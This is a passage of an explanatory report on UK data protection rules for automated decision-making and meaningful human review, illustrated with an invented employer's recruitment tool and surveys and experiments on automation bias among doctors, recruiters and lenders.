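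Making representations means giving one's own view of the decision and supplying information that the organisation may have missed. Contesting a decision means challenging it or appealing against it. The ICO expects that people will often use these rights together with the right to human intervention. The organisation must act on a request without undue delay and within one month, although it can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several. The ICO says that the process should reflect how far a decision's effects can be reversed within a certain time. This is a good reason for employers to review rejections before they fill a vacancy, since someone else may otherwise have the job by the time the organisation responds.

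The ICO distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Involvement happens while the organisation is making the decision, and it determines whether the decision is solely automated. Intervention happens only after the decision, at the affected person's request.

The standards for the two reviewers are almost the same. A person who intervenes needs authority to change the outcome, suitable training, and access to the facts the system used. They should also consider any new evidence from the person affected. Spot checks cannot replace this review because the organisation starts them, whereas the law gives the individual the right to a review. The ICO also advises organisations to monitor the results, because frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system.

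The Act lets a law enforcement authority withhold the safeguards where necessary for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation. The authority must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable. The affected person doesn't have to ask for this review and may not know about it.

An organisation that breaches Article 22B or 22C can be fined up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

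### What is law and what is still a draft

Articles 22A to 22D are statute, but the five criteria are the ICO's draft interpretation. The ICO (2026) consulted on the draft from 31 March to 29 May. The accompanying *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently, which helps explain why the regulator wanted to clarify the concept.

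Neither the final guidance nor the statutory code seems to have appeared. In an August advisory, *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter expected the guidance that summer, but the ICO's timetable in *Technology* gave "Winter 2026". On 13 November, in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, the ICO still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. On its landing page for the draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the ICO says the previous version will stay available until it has finished the new one.

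The planned code will carry more legal weight than the guidance. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 (SI 2026/425) require the ICO to prepare a code of practice on the use of personal data in AI and automated decision-making, including a part on children's data. The regulations impose no new duties on businesses. Arnold & Porter expect the code to take effect in 2027. Courts will then have to take it into account in relevant cases, as will the ICO when enforcing the law. The guidance will inform the code, so the five criteria may gain some of that legal weight if they are kept after the consultation.

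The code may also deal with AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps without waiting for a person. The ICO's call for evidence on agents ran from 8 October to 20 November 2026, and automated decision-making was one of its six themes. If an agent searched for candidates, ranked them and sent out rejections, a reviewer who saw only the final list could not consider the people the agent had already rejected.

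Ministers could change the test for meaningful human involvement before or after the code appears. Article 22D lets them make regulations stating that particular cases do or do not meet the test, adding to the safeguards, or specifying how organisations must provide them. Both Houses of Parliament would have to approve the regulations. Ministers could, for example, rule out clicking through a list of scores, or accept some quick form of review.

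### Public bodies and financial firms

Public bodies and financial firms have rules or guidance on top of data protection law. As Crick summarises it, the *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, published in 2025, advises government organisations using AI to keep people in control at important stages, have a person confirm high-risk decisions, and provide ways to intervene and review results. It is guidance, so a claimant who loses a benefit cannot rely on it in the way they can rely on Article 22C.

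The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies a common format for publishing information about their algorithmic tools. Government policy makes it compulsory for central departments, mainly for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or interact directly with the public. Each record includes how staff use the tool's output, what training they receive and how people can appeal. These records can help outsiders ask better questions, but a department can describe its review procedure accurately without knowing how many errors its reviewers catch.

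In finance, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives at banks, insurers and most other regulated firms responsible for particular parts of the business. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can act against a responsible executive who did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, also expects some banks to make a senior manager accountable for the risks of their models. This applies to banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements.

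Making an executive accountable makes it harder for a lender to put all the blame on the loan officer who approved a wrong score, but it does not in itself make the loan officer any better at spotting errors. An executive who relied on loan officers to correct a credit-scoring tool would be in a much stronger position with test results showing that they do than with a written policy that they review every case.

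### What Parliament's human rights committee wants

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants Parliament to strengthen and clarify the UK GDPR's rules on automated decisions. According to Crick, the committee argues that reviewers should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. This would be stricter than the ICO's draft test, which says that a reviewer should consider the relevant data but doesn't list independence among its five criteria. It would also be difficult to meet when the recruiter sees a red score before reading the application.

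The recommendation is part of a larger proposal. The committee's report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concludes that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify risks. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. Its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), calls for an AI bill with stricter duties for riskier systems, prior approval for some of them, and a single independent regulator.

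Rijo (2026), *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 formal recommendations in the report. One would require organisations to disclose and explain their use of any AI system with significant effects on people. This could matter more to the Leeds applicants than a stricter definition of meaningful human involvement, because they would learn about the tool and its purpose even if a recruiter had been meaningfully involved in the decision. The safeguards in Article 22C do not apply in that case.

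In July 2024 the government promised to seek legislation for the most powerful AI models, but it had not introduced a dedicated bill by the time the committee reported. It had two months to reply to the report, and the campaign group Privacy International says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed with no commitments. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British bill, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). For now, employers have to follow Articles 22A to 22D.

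### How the rules change an employer's incentives

In the UK, the rules on automated decisions do not cover a decision with meaningful human involvement. Article 22 of the EU's GDPR restricts decisions that lack such involvement, but having it does not take a system out of the EU AI Act's high-risk class. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects Article 22 with an €825 million fine for Uber.

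The table compares the positions of the two offices, assuming that the AI Act covers their version of the tool.

| | Leeds | Rotterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes a meaningful part in the rejection | Lawful with the four safeguards, if the tool uses no sensitive data and the employer has a lawful basis | Lawful only if necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, with safeguards |
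| A recruiter takes a meaningful part | Articles 22B and 22C do not apply | Article 22 may not apply, depending on how strongly the decision draws on the score |
| Duty to assign competent overseers | No general equivalent of the AI Act's duty | From 2 December 2027, whoever makes the final decision |

The Chambers legal commentary *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* gives UK employers two options. They can acknowledge that their decisions are solely automated and provide the safeguards, or make sure human involvement is meaningful.

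The first option may be attractive because it could save recruiters time. The invented employer's figures cover both offices, but suppose UK rules applied to all 3,000 red applications a month. If recruiters reviewed every one, each minute spent per application would add up to 50 hours of work a month. If the employer automated the rejections and one rejected applicant in ten asked for human intervention, recruiters would review only 300 applications, and each minute per application would add up to five hours.

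The saving harms the people wrongly rejected. If they were no more likely to ask for a review than anyone else, the 300 requests would include about 15 of the 150 wrong scores. Even if reviewers corrected all 15, 135 suitable applicants would remain rejected. Good explanations could reduce that number, because people who knew the tool had missed a qualification would have more reason to complain. But an employer that wanted fewer complaints would have less incentive to explain its decisions well.

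If a recruiter reads every red application, all 150 have a chance of being noticed before rejection, and the employer doesn't have to provide the safeguards. But the employer could avoid the safeguards this way even if the review achieves very little. A recruiter might open each application, understand the tool and have full authority, yet nearly always defer to the score. If the ICO or a court accepted this as meaningful involvement, the applicants would have no right under Article 22C to an explanation or a second review. They could be worse off than if the employer had admitted that the tool made the decision.

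UK law therefore gives employers a reason to interpret "meaningful" human involvement broadly, and some may do so without realising it. Arnold & Porter note that the ICO's research found several employers that were probably making solely automated decisions but did not know or acknowledge it.

The Rotterdam office has less to gain from stretching the term, because it cannot avoid the AI Act's duties by adding a recruiter. It will have to assign competent overseers with enough authority and support in any case. Once it is paying for those people, letting them take a real part in each rejection also strengthens its position under the GDPR. The AI Act does create a temptation to avoid the high-risk class by choosing a tool that only extracts details from CVs, or to keep using an older design that the Act exempts.

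An employer with offices in both places could use one procedure for everyone. A recruiter would read each red application before rejecting it, and rejected applicants would get a specific explanation and could ask for another review. UK law would not require the explanation or the second review if the recruiter's involvement was meaningful. Providing them anyway would give wrongly rejected applicants another chance, and would reduce the employer's legal risk if the ICO later decided that its recruiters had not been meaningfully involved.

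## How organisations arrange oversight now

In a survey quoted in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, 84 per cent of UK businesses using AI said that a person checks its outputs, 67 per cent said they do so to a significant extent and only 2 per cent said they do no checking. But when the ICO talked to employers about recruitment tools and reviewed the evidence they provided, it concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions, although most of them believed their managers were deciding.

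### What businesses say about checking

The figures come from *AI Adoption Research*, a telephone survey for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Between February and May 2025, interviewers spoke to 3,500 private businesses with at least five employees, although the ICO dates the survey to 2024. The 700 businesses that used AI were asked how much human oversight they applied to its outputs or decisions. The exact wording of the question is uncertain, because DSIT's report prints a different one under the results, about how many staff will use AI in future.

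Of the 700, 67 per cent reported "significant" input or checking, 17 per cent "some", 10 per cent "a little" and 2 per cent none. The rest said that it varied or that they didn't know. The ICO's 84 per cent is the sum of the first two groups. The interviewers asked to speak to the person responsible for technology, who may not know how long a colleague spends on each output.

Few of the answers can have been about decisions like the invented employer's. Among the businesses using AI, 85 per cent used it to process or write text. Marketing and administration were the most common areas of actual or planned use, at 72 per cent each, compared with 26 per cent for human resources. One small firm used ChatGPT to write blog posts and expected whoever had asked for the post to know the subject and proofread the result. That check is sensible, but it is much easier than checking a red score, because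 the reader can see the whole output and already knows what it should say.

DSIT's researchers also held 100 longer interviews, some with businesses that did not use AI. Most businesses that used AI said someone always reviewed the outputs, usually the person who had used the tool. Only a few had a specific procedure, usually a checklist. Some did no checking, often because they had only just started using AI or seldom used it. One large business said "There is no oversight required" for its time-saving uses of ChatGPT.

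A business that leaves checking to each user is unlikely to have a record of what people checked or missed. Its answer to a telephone survey then depends on what the respondent assumes colleagues do.

### Reviewing scores on a dashboard

The best evidence on decisions about people comes from the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026. It draws on voluntary conversations with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, which the ICO stresses were not an audit or investigation. The ICO studied the employers' processes, not the results for applicants, so it did not count wrongful rejections or test whether reviewers caught errors. It reports most findings without numbers, using phrases such as "many employers". Employers that volunteer to talk to a regulator may be more careful than those that don't, but the ICO had no comparison group to test this.

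According to the ICO's *Key findings*, employers mostly used these tools for jobs that attract many applicants, and for graduate or early-career jobs where a CV reveals little. They used them early in hiring, before applicants had met anyone. Some tools scored CVs and written answers, others scored games or psychometric tests, and some assessed speech in video interviews to predict the applicant's personality. Employers said the tools shortened hiring times and improved staff retention.

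Most employers regarded the tools as support for human decisions. They generally told the ICO that hiring managers had to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and manually choose who went on to the next stage. But they could not consistently show what they had done to stop managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. Some candidates were rejected without anyone intervening.

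The managers' behaviour makes sense if their task is to fill a vacancy. In one of the ICO's examples, a company gets about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. Spending ten minutes on each application would take about 1,670 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. The company can fill all 100 jobs with high-scoring applicants and never open most of the other applications. An interview will probably reveal that an applicant's score was too high, but the company may never find out that it rejected a suitable applicant.

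### Red, amber and green candidates

One of the ICO's case studies describes an employer much like the invented one. A manager can see each candidate's overall colour and a copy of their answers to the tool's questions. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but in practice looks at the green candidates first, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the red rejections are solely automated, even though the manager makes each of them.

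This manager has much of what the ICO's draft test requires, including training, access to the answers and a chance to act before the rejection takes effect. But the manager doesn't use them for the red candidates. An inspector who looked only at the training material and the dashboard would probably find nothing wrong.

The green candidates get a real review, in which a person weighs up their score, profile and answers. The ICO does not say how the law treats the amber candidates, but by its reasoning the answer would differ from one candidate to the next. If a manager rejected two people with the same amber score, one after reading their answers and the other without reading them, only the second would have a right to the safeguards in Article 22C. If the system recorded only the manager's click, the employer could not tell which of the two had that right.

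The ICO contrasts this with a recruiter who goes through all the scores, profiles and answers, can also consult CVs, and then decides whether each candidate should progress. It accepts this as meaningful human involvement, although the two employers could have bought the same tool.

The case study also shows how little the survey figures reveal. Suppose the invented employer's recruiters began to read all 1,500 green applications and half of the 1,500 amber ones each month, but still rejected the red ones unread. They would be reading 2,250 of the 6,000 applications, and the employer could honestly tell an interviewer that it did significant checking, even though the recruiters would not catch any of the 150 wrong red scores.

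Figures on how many organisations make automated decisions have a similar weakness. In 2024, 1 per cent of UK businesses that handled digital personal data, and 10 per cent of large ones, reported automated decision-making. The ICO's impact assessment attributes these low figures to organisations describing many systems as "decision support" because people are still involved. But employers in *Recruitment rewired* used the same description for decisions that the ICO considered solely automated, so the true figures may well be higher.

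Zinc, a company that sells background checks, surveyed 1,000 UK recruitment and human resources professionals, and 37 per cent said they automated rejections entirely. That figure is not directly comparable with the 1 per cent, which covers businesses of every kind. Still, people who handle rejections are in a better position to know whether anyone reads the applications.

### Sign-off by a manager

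Organisations can also require a person to approve an output before it takes effect. DSIT's interviewees described AI-powered machinery, mainly in construction, that would not run until someone authorised the task. This can work well if the person can see what the machine is about to do.

Approval is less useful when the approver sees only the system's conclusion or has to meet a target. Uber and the managers of Australia's Robodebt scheme could both name the people who were supposed to check the output, but this did not show that anyone had checked it properly.

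Suppose the invented employer asked a senior recruiter to sign a list of rejections at the end of each working day. With 20 working days in a month, each list would have 150 names, seven or eight of them wrongly marked red. If the list gave only names and colours, the recruiter couldn't tell which ones were wrong.

In the public sector, software often chooses which cases people see before anyone signs them off. By November 2025, the government's register of algorithmic tools listed more than 100 systems, according to the ICO's impact assessment. Their uses included detecting welfare fraud, scoring the risk of Universal Credit claims, checking compliance with child maintenance rules and choosing which tax cases to investigate. Officials who examine only the cases a tool selects can clear someone it wrongly flagged, but they won't discover a case it missed.

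The Department for Work and Pensions estimates that its algorithms for detecting Universal Credit fraud could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. Robodebt is a reason to ask whether managers turn this expected saving into a target for individual officials.

### Approval for selected cases in finance

Banks and insurers often let an AI system handle routine cases and send difficult ones to a person. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports the results of *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The survey found that 55 per cent of AI uses involved some automated decision-making. Of these, 24 per cent (about 13 per cent of all uses) were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system could make a range of decisions alone but needed human oversight for "critical or ambiguous"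 ones. Another 2 per cent of all uses were fully autonomous.

This arrangement depends on who decides which cases are ambiguous. If the system decides, a person may never see the mistakes it makes with high confidence. The invented employer could treat its amber applications as the ambiguous ones and have recruiters read all 1,500, but the 150 wrong scores would remain among the red applications, which nobody would open.

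The regulators' next survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), was published in October and included questions about AI agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results. Of the 196 firms that took part, 105 completed the full survey with the questions about agents, and each could report more than one kind of use.

| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
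|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within set rules | 46% |
| Act alone, but need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% |

Twice as many firms had agents that act within set rules as had agents that need approval for certain actions. People write the rules in advance but may not check individual actions. This matters less for the productivity and coding agents that firms used most than it would for lending decisions. No more than 9 per cent of the firms used agents, or planned to use them in the coming year, for sensitive tasks such as making payments, executing trades or approving outcomes for customers.

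The 2024 figure is a share of AI uses, while the 2026 figure is a share of firms that answered questions about agents, so the 2 per cent in this table does not mean that autonomy has stayed the same. In the 2026 survey, a bank with one highly autonomous agent counts the same as a bank with a hundred.

Financial firms have doubts about case-by-case approval too. Jakubowski (2026) reported in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* that people in the industry had told the Bank of England their usual controls were under strain as generative AI and agents moved into core processes.

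### Approving the system without seeing the cases

Some organisations review the system instead of its individual outputs. A committee examines a proposed tool, perhaps with its risk assessment and the provider's test results, and decides whether staff may use it. The committee can stop a bad purchase, which no reviewer of individual cases can do. But after approving the tool, it doesn't see what happens to applicants or borrowers unless somebody collects and reports that information.

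In finance, AI policies are more common than monitoring or review. DIGIT reports that 94 per cent of the firms in the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems, and a similar share reported periodic reviews. A firm without such checks might learn of a problem only when a customer or member of staff raised it.

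The ICO also found gaps at the approval stage. Some of the employers it spoke to had started using a tool without completing a full data protection impact assessment, a document setting out the risks to people's data. Many of the assessments it reviewed did not meet the legal minimum. Many employers had not fully assessed whether their recruitment process was fair, though a few regularly checked its results for bias.

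A committee at the invented employer might approve the tool because the proposal said that recruiters would make the final decision. If the committee then received only monthly totals for each colour, it would be no more likely to find the 150 wrong red scores than a manager who watches those totals.

Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, nevertheless considered overall accountability at the top more important than a person in the loop, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026). As with the UK's rules for senior managers, this accountability helps only if the executives who hold it ask for evidence about individual cases.

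### Review after a complaint

Finally, an organisation can let the system decide and have a person look at the decision only if someone objects. The ICO found that many employers had standard procedures for contesting a recruitment decision. However, its detailed findings, in the chapter *Transparency and safeguards*, mention only two employers that offered human intervention to review a decision. Both treated it as a general way to settle disputes, because they did not think they were making automated decisions.

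The procedure can fail before a request arrives. In one case study, an employer's privacy notice linked to an online form for requesting human intervention or contesting an automated decision, but the employer never directed candidates to the notice during recruitment. Another employer's privacy policy listed the right to human intervention but said only that screening "may be automated". Candidates got no further information before or after the decision, so they had little basis for deciding whether to use the right.

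In another case study, an employer used a chatbot to interview candidates and software to decide who would get a face-to-face interview. Its emails gave candidates information about the decision and mentioned their right to human intervention. The emails were more informative than most of what the ICO saw, but the employer had no way of handling requests for human intervention.

Almost all the employers the ICO asked said that rejected candidates rarely queried or contested a decision. The ICO says it cannot tell why from its evidence. Candidates may have accepted the decisions, known nothing about the tool, or thought that complaining would be pointless. Employers should not treat the low number of challenges as evidence that their tools are accurate.

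An employer can learn from even a small number of complaints if it compares the errors found with the number of cases reviewed. Suppose one in 100 of the invented employer's rejected applicants asked for a review. Recruiters would look at 30 red scores a month and, if the requests came at random and the recruiters caught every error, would reverse one or two. Dividing those reversals by the 30 cases reviewed would give an estimated error rate of about 5 per cent, which is the true rate among the red scores, whereas dividing them by all 3,000 rejections would make the tool seem almost perfect. Real complaints do not come at random, so the employer could treat the 5 per cent figure only as a reason to check more of the rejections itself.

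## When human reviewers catch AI errors and when they do not

In experiments, people often follow an AI system's wrong advice, even when they are trained professionals with plenty of time. How often depends on the task, their experience and how the system presents its answer. Some changes to presentation have improved people's decisions, but none has made reviewers reliable.

### Doctors given wrong advice

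Medical trials supply some of the clearest evidence, because researchers can use cases with a known diagnosis and plant errors in the advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 doctors with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The researchers derived the case ratings from three language models of different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, although the true effect could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

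In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested explanations instead of warnings. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each, with scans, and left in any errors GPT-4 had made by itself. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

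| What the radiologists saw | Accuracy compared with no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | +5.0 points (may be chance) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | +2.5 points (may be chance) | 63–80% (first item on the list) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors notice and correct errors. Their figures support this only weakly, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80 per cent of cases against 75 per cent). The benefit remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases where all three versions were equally right or equally wrong. That comparison left out some of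 the cases where AI advice mattered most.

A smaller trial in Pakistan in 2025 measured how much wrong AI advice lowered doctors' scores on diagnostic cases. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult error-free advice from ChatGPT-4o on six cases, and the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored 84.9 per cent and the second 73.3 per cent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Using the advice was optional, but about 70 per cent of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

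The trial had no group working without AI, so part of that gap is help the second group didn't get rather than harm from the errors. It also had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the 20 hours of training helped. It does show that doctors remained vulnerable to AI errors after the kind of course an employer might offer its reviewers.

Experience gives reviewers some protection against AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

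| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right. An employer that looked only at overall accuracy could therefore miss a large difference in how well its reviewers resist wrong suggestions.

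### Recruiters and lenders

The two largest experiments on decisions like the invented employer's produced very different results. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington asked 528 people in the United States to choose three of five candidates for a job interview. (This Wilson is not the one who wrote *Humanwashing*.) Each participant did this four times, once without AI and three times with simulated AI recommendations. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Asian, Black or Hispanic. The fifth lacked the qualifications.

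Participants showed no significant racial preference when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When the AI strongly favoured one group for a high-status job, they favoured the same group about 90 per cent of the time. When its bias was more moderate, they favoured that group at close to the same rate as the AI. The recommendations influenced even participants who considered them poor.

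This experiment shows how easily a biased system can settle a close choice. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment did not test whether people would accept a clearly wrong recommendation. Participants still chose that candidate in 15 per cent of rounds, which the researchers excluded. Those choices suggest that some participants were paying little attention. Each participant also had only two biased rounds, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern.

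In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well. Some professionals had no AI, while others had either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a generic one that favoured men and Germans.

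The professionals hardly followed either system. Even when the AI's advice was strongest, they took it only 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the biased one. Recruiters using the generic AI chose applicants who averaged 59.9 correct sums, about the same as recruiters without AI (59.1). The applicants it recommended averaged 64.8. This gap probably overstates the value of the advice, because the researchers had trained the AI on the same pool of applicants.

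Although the professionals mostly ignored the advice, the biased AI still made them less likely to pick Italians. Men who worked alone tended to favour women, but those who used the biased AI tended to favour men.

Several things could explain the difference between 90 and 55 per cent. The American participants were choosing between nearly equal candidates and had no financial stake in the result, so the recommendation was a convenient tie-breaker. The European professionals had a financial reason to think for themselves, and many had firm preferences about age, income and education. The two figures also measure different things, since the first describes the racial balance of a shortlist and the second describes agreement on individual applicants.

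Neither group provided good oversight. The Americans adopted the AI's bias, while the Europeans rejected good advice as readily as bad. A deployer might mistake the Europeans' high override rate for independent judgement, although their choices were no better than chance.

Reviewers' own reports are of little use for measuring how much they rely on a system. Gaudeul and colleagues found no relationship between how much the professionals said they had relied on the AI and how often they followed it.

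### Losing skill after using AI

A reviewer who works with AI for months may also become worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors in Poland who examine the bowel with a camera, with AI that can mark possible growths on the screen. Before the doctors began using the AI, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. After they began using it, they found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without it.

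The Hospitalist reports that the decline appeared in every centre but varied greatly between them. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors or patients to groups, so other changes over the same period could explain part of the decline. Other research is more reassuring. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, mentions a prospective trial that found no gain or loss of skill, and a journal editorial on another study is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*.

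The Polish result is a reason to watch for skill loss but not to assume it. It matters most to organisations that expect staff to take over when a system fails. If the invented employer's recruiters stopped reading red applications for a year, they might find them harder to assess when the tool was switched off.

### When people and AI do better together

*Humanwashing*, by Wilson and colleagues, summarises a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. There were losses in decision tasks and gains in tasks that involved creating something. The combination beat both when the people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

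A doctor who is right 70 per cent of the time might reach 80 per cent with help from an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time on its own. The combination would fail this demanding comparison, even though the doctor's patients would be better off than before. The pattern makes sense if people need some skill of their own to judge when the AI is wrong.

Results since then are mixed. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases, with or without access to GPT-4. Doctors with access scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points more than the doctors without it. The European recruiters and lenders also did worse than the AI they were using. The American radiologists, however, did better than unaided colleagues when they saw step-by-step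 reasoning, so the form of the advice can matter.

### A confident answer seen first

Once people have seen an answer, they may look for reasons to accept it instead of working out their own. The mammogram experiment encouraged this by starting with ten correct suggestions. A run like that can also happen by chance. At the invented employer, 95 per cent of red scores are right, so a new recruiter has a 60 per cent chance of seeing no mistake in the first ten.

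The traffic-light trial is the best evidence that a warning can help, but it has two practical limits. All the doctors in the warning group saw both the general accuracy figure and the rating for each case, so it is unclear which one made the difference. The ratings also depended on other language models, which could make the same mistakes as ChatGPT, so a wrong answer could get a green light.

The employer's colours rate the applicant, whereas the traffic lights rated the AI's advice. A recruiter therefore cannot tell from a red rating how likely the score is to be wrong.

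Organisations could also make reviewers record a decision before they see the AI's, but none of these experiments tested this remedy. The doctors in Pakistan could decide for themselves before consulting ChatGPT, and its wrong advice still lowered their scores, so organisations would probably have to hide the output until the reviewer had entered an answer. Even then, a reviewer could enter a careless first answer and change it to match the AI's.

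### Rare errors

Reviewers who seldom meet an error have little reason to expect one. The experiments could not measure this effect well because they contained so many errors. Errors made up half of the recommendations in the flawed version of the trial in Pakistan, 30 per cent of the suggestions in the main part of the mammogram experiment, and between 20 and 35 per cent of GPT-4's diagnoses for the American radiologists. By comparison, only 5 per cent of the invented employer's red scores are wrong.

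A doctor who notices two strange recommendations in the first four cases will probably check the rest more carefully. A recruiter might reject 50 people before a wrong score comes up, and could then miss it. Reviewers at work may therefore catch a smaller share of errors than the experiments suggest. A deployer can expose reviewers to errors more often by adding seeded cases (test cases with known answers), but none of these studies tested whether this keeps people alert.

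### Time pressure

Reviewers presumably miss more errors when rushed, but these experiments provide little evidence of how many more. The University of Washington researchers allowed four minutes per round, about a minute for each qualified candidate, to imitate real recruitment. Every participant had the same limit, so the researchers could not compare rushed decisions with slower ones.

The trial in Pakistan shows that more time is not enough by itself. The doctors had 75 minutes for six cases, about 12.5 minutes each, and wrong advice still affected them. If the invented employer gave its recruiters that long for each of the 3,000 red applications, they would need 625 hours a month and could still miss errors.

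### Missing information

A reviewer can correct an AI's error only by having information the AI lacks or by reasoning better from the same information. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals and the AI had the same six facts about each applicant, including age, education and an interview score. The professionals therefore had little to add, and the AI was better at weighing the facts. Some professionals later said in interviews that they could judge "soft" qualities better than an AI, but the experiment did not let them meet the applicants.

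How easily the reviewer can check the output also matters. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. A recruiter can check in seconds whether an applicant lacks a forklift licence, but not whether a low score for "potential" is right.

Researchers have tested explanations more than any other remedy, but explanations have not worked consistently. According to the review, they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Format made a large difference in the radiologists' results. Radiologists who saw a ranked list of diagnoses were at least twice as likely to follow a wrong first suggestion as those who saw a single diagnosis, even though a ranked list seems to invite doctors to consider alternatives and resembles the way they normally reason.

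The most useful explanation for the invented employer would probably be one that a recruiter could check, such as "no evidence of a food hygiene certificate", with a link to the relevant part of the application. None of these studies tested that format.

### The reviewer's own bias

Reviewers may disagree with a system because they are prejudiced rather than because it is wrong. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals first stated their preferences, then tended to choose applicants who matched those preferences, with or without AI. Only 17 per cent said gender was irrelevant, and only 10 per cent said nationality was. German professionals tended to reject Italians even when they used the fair AI.

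Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether AI might increase the effect of prejudice by doing the difficult weighing of qualifications and leaving people free to let their preferences sway the final choice. They found no clear sign of this. People's preferences had about as much influence with AI as without it.

A fairer system therefore corrects only some of the bias in final decisions. Men who used the fair AI chose men and women about equally often, but German professionals still showed a preference based on nationality. Organisations need to check final decisions for bias as well as the system's output, because reviewers can reintroduce bias that the provider removed.

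Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested a remedy aimed at reviewers by having some participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and some employers use similar tests in training. Participants who took it were up to 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. But none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant, so the result is a better reason to run another trial than to start a training programme. Caliskan, one of the researchers, said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that the people using AI should not bear all the responsibility, because the scientists who build the systems know the risks.

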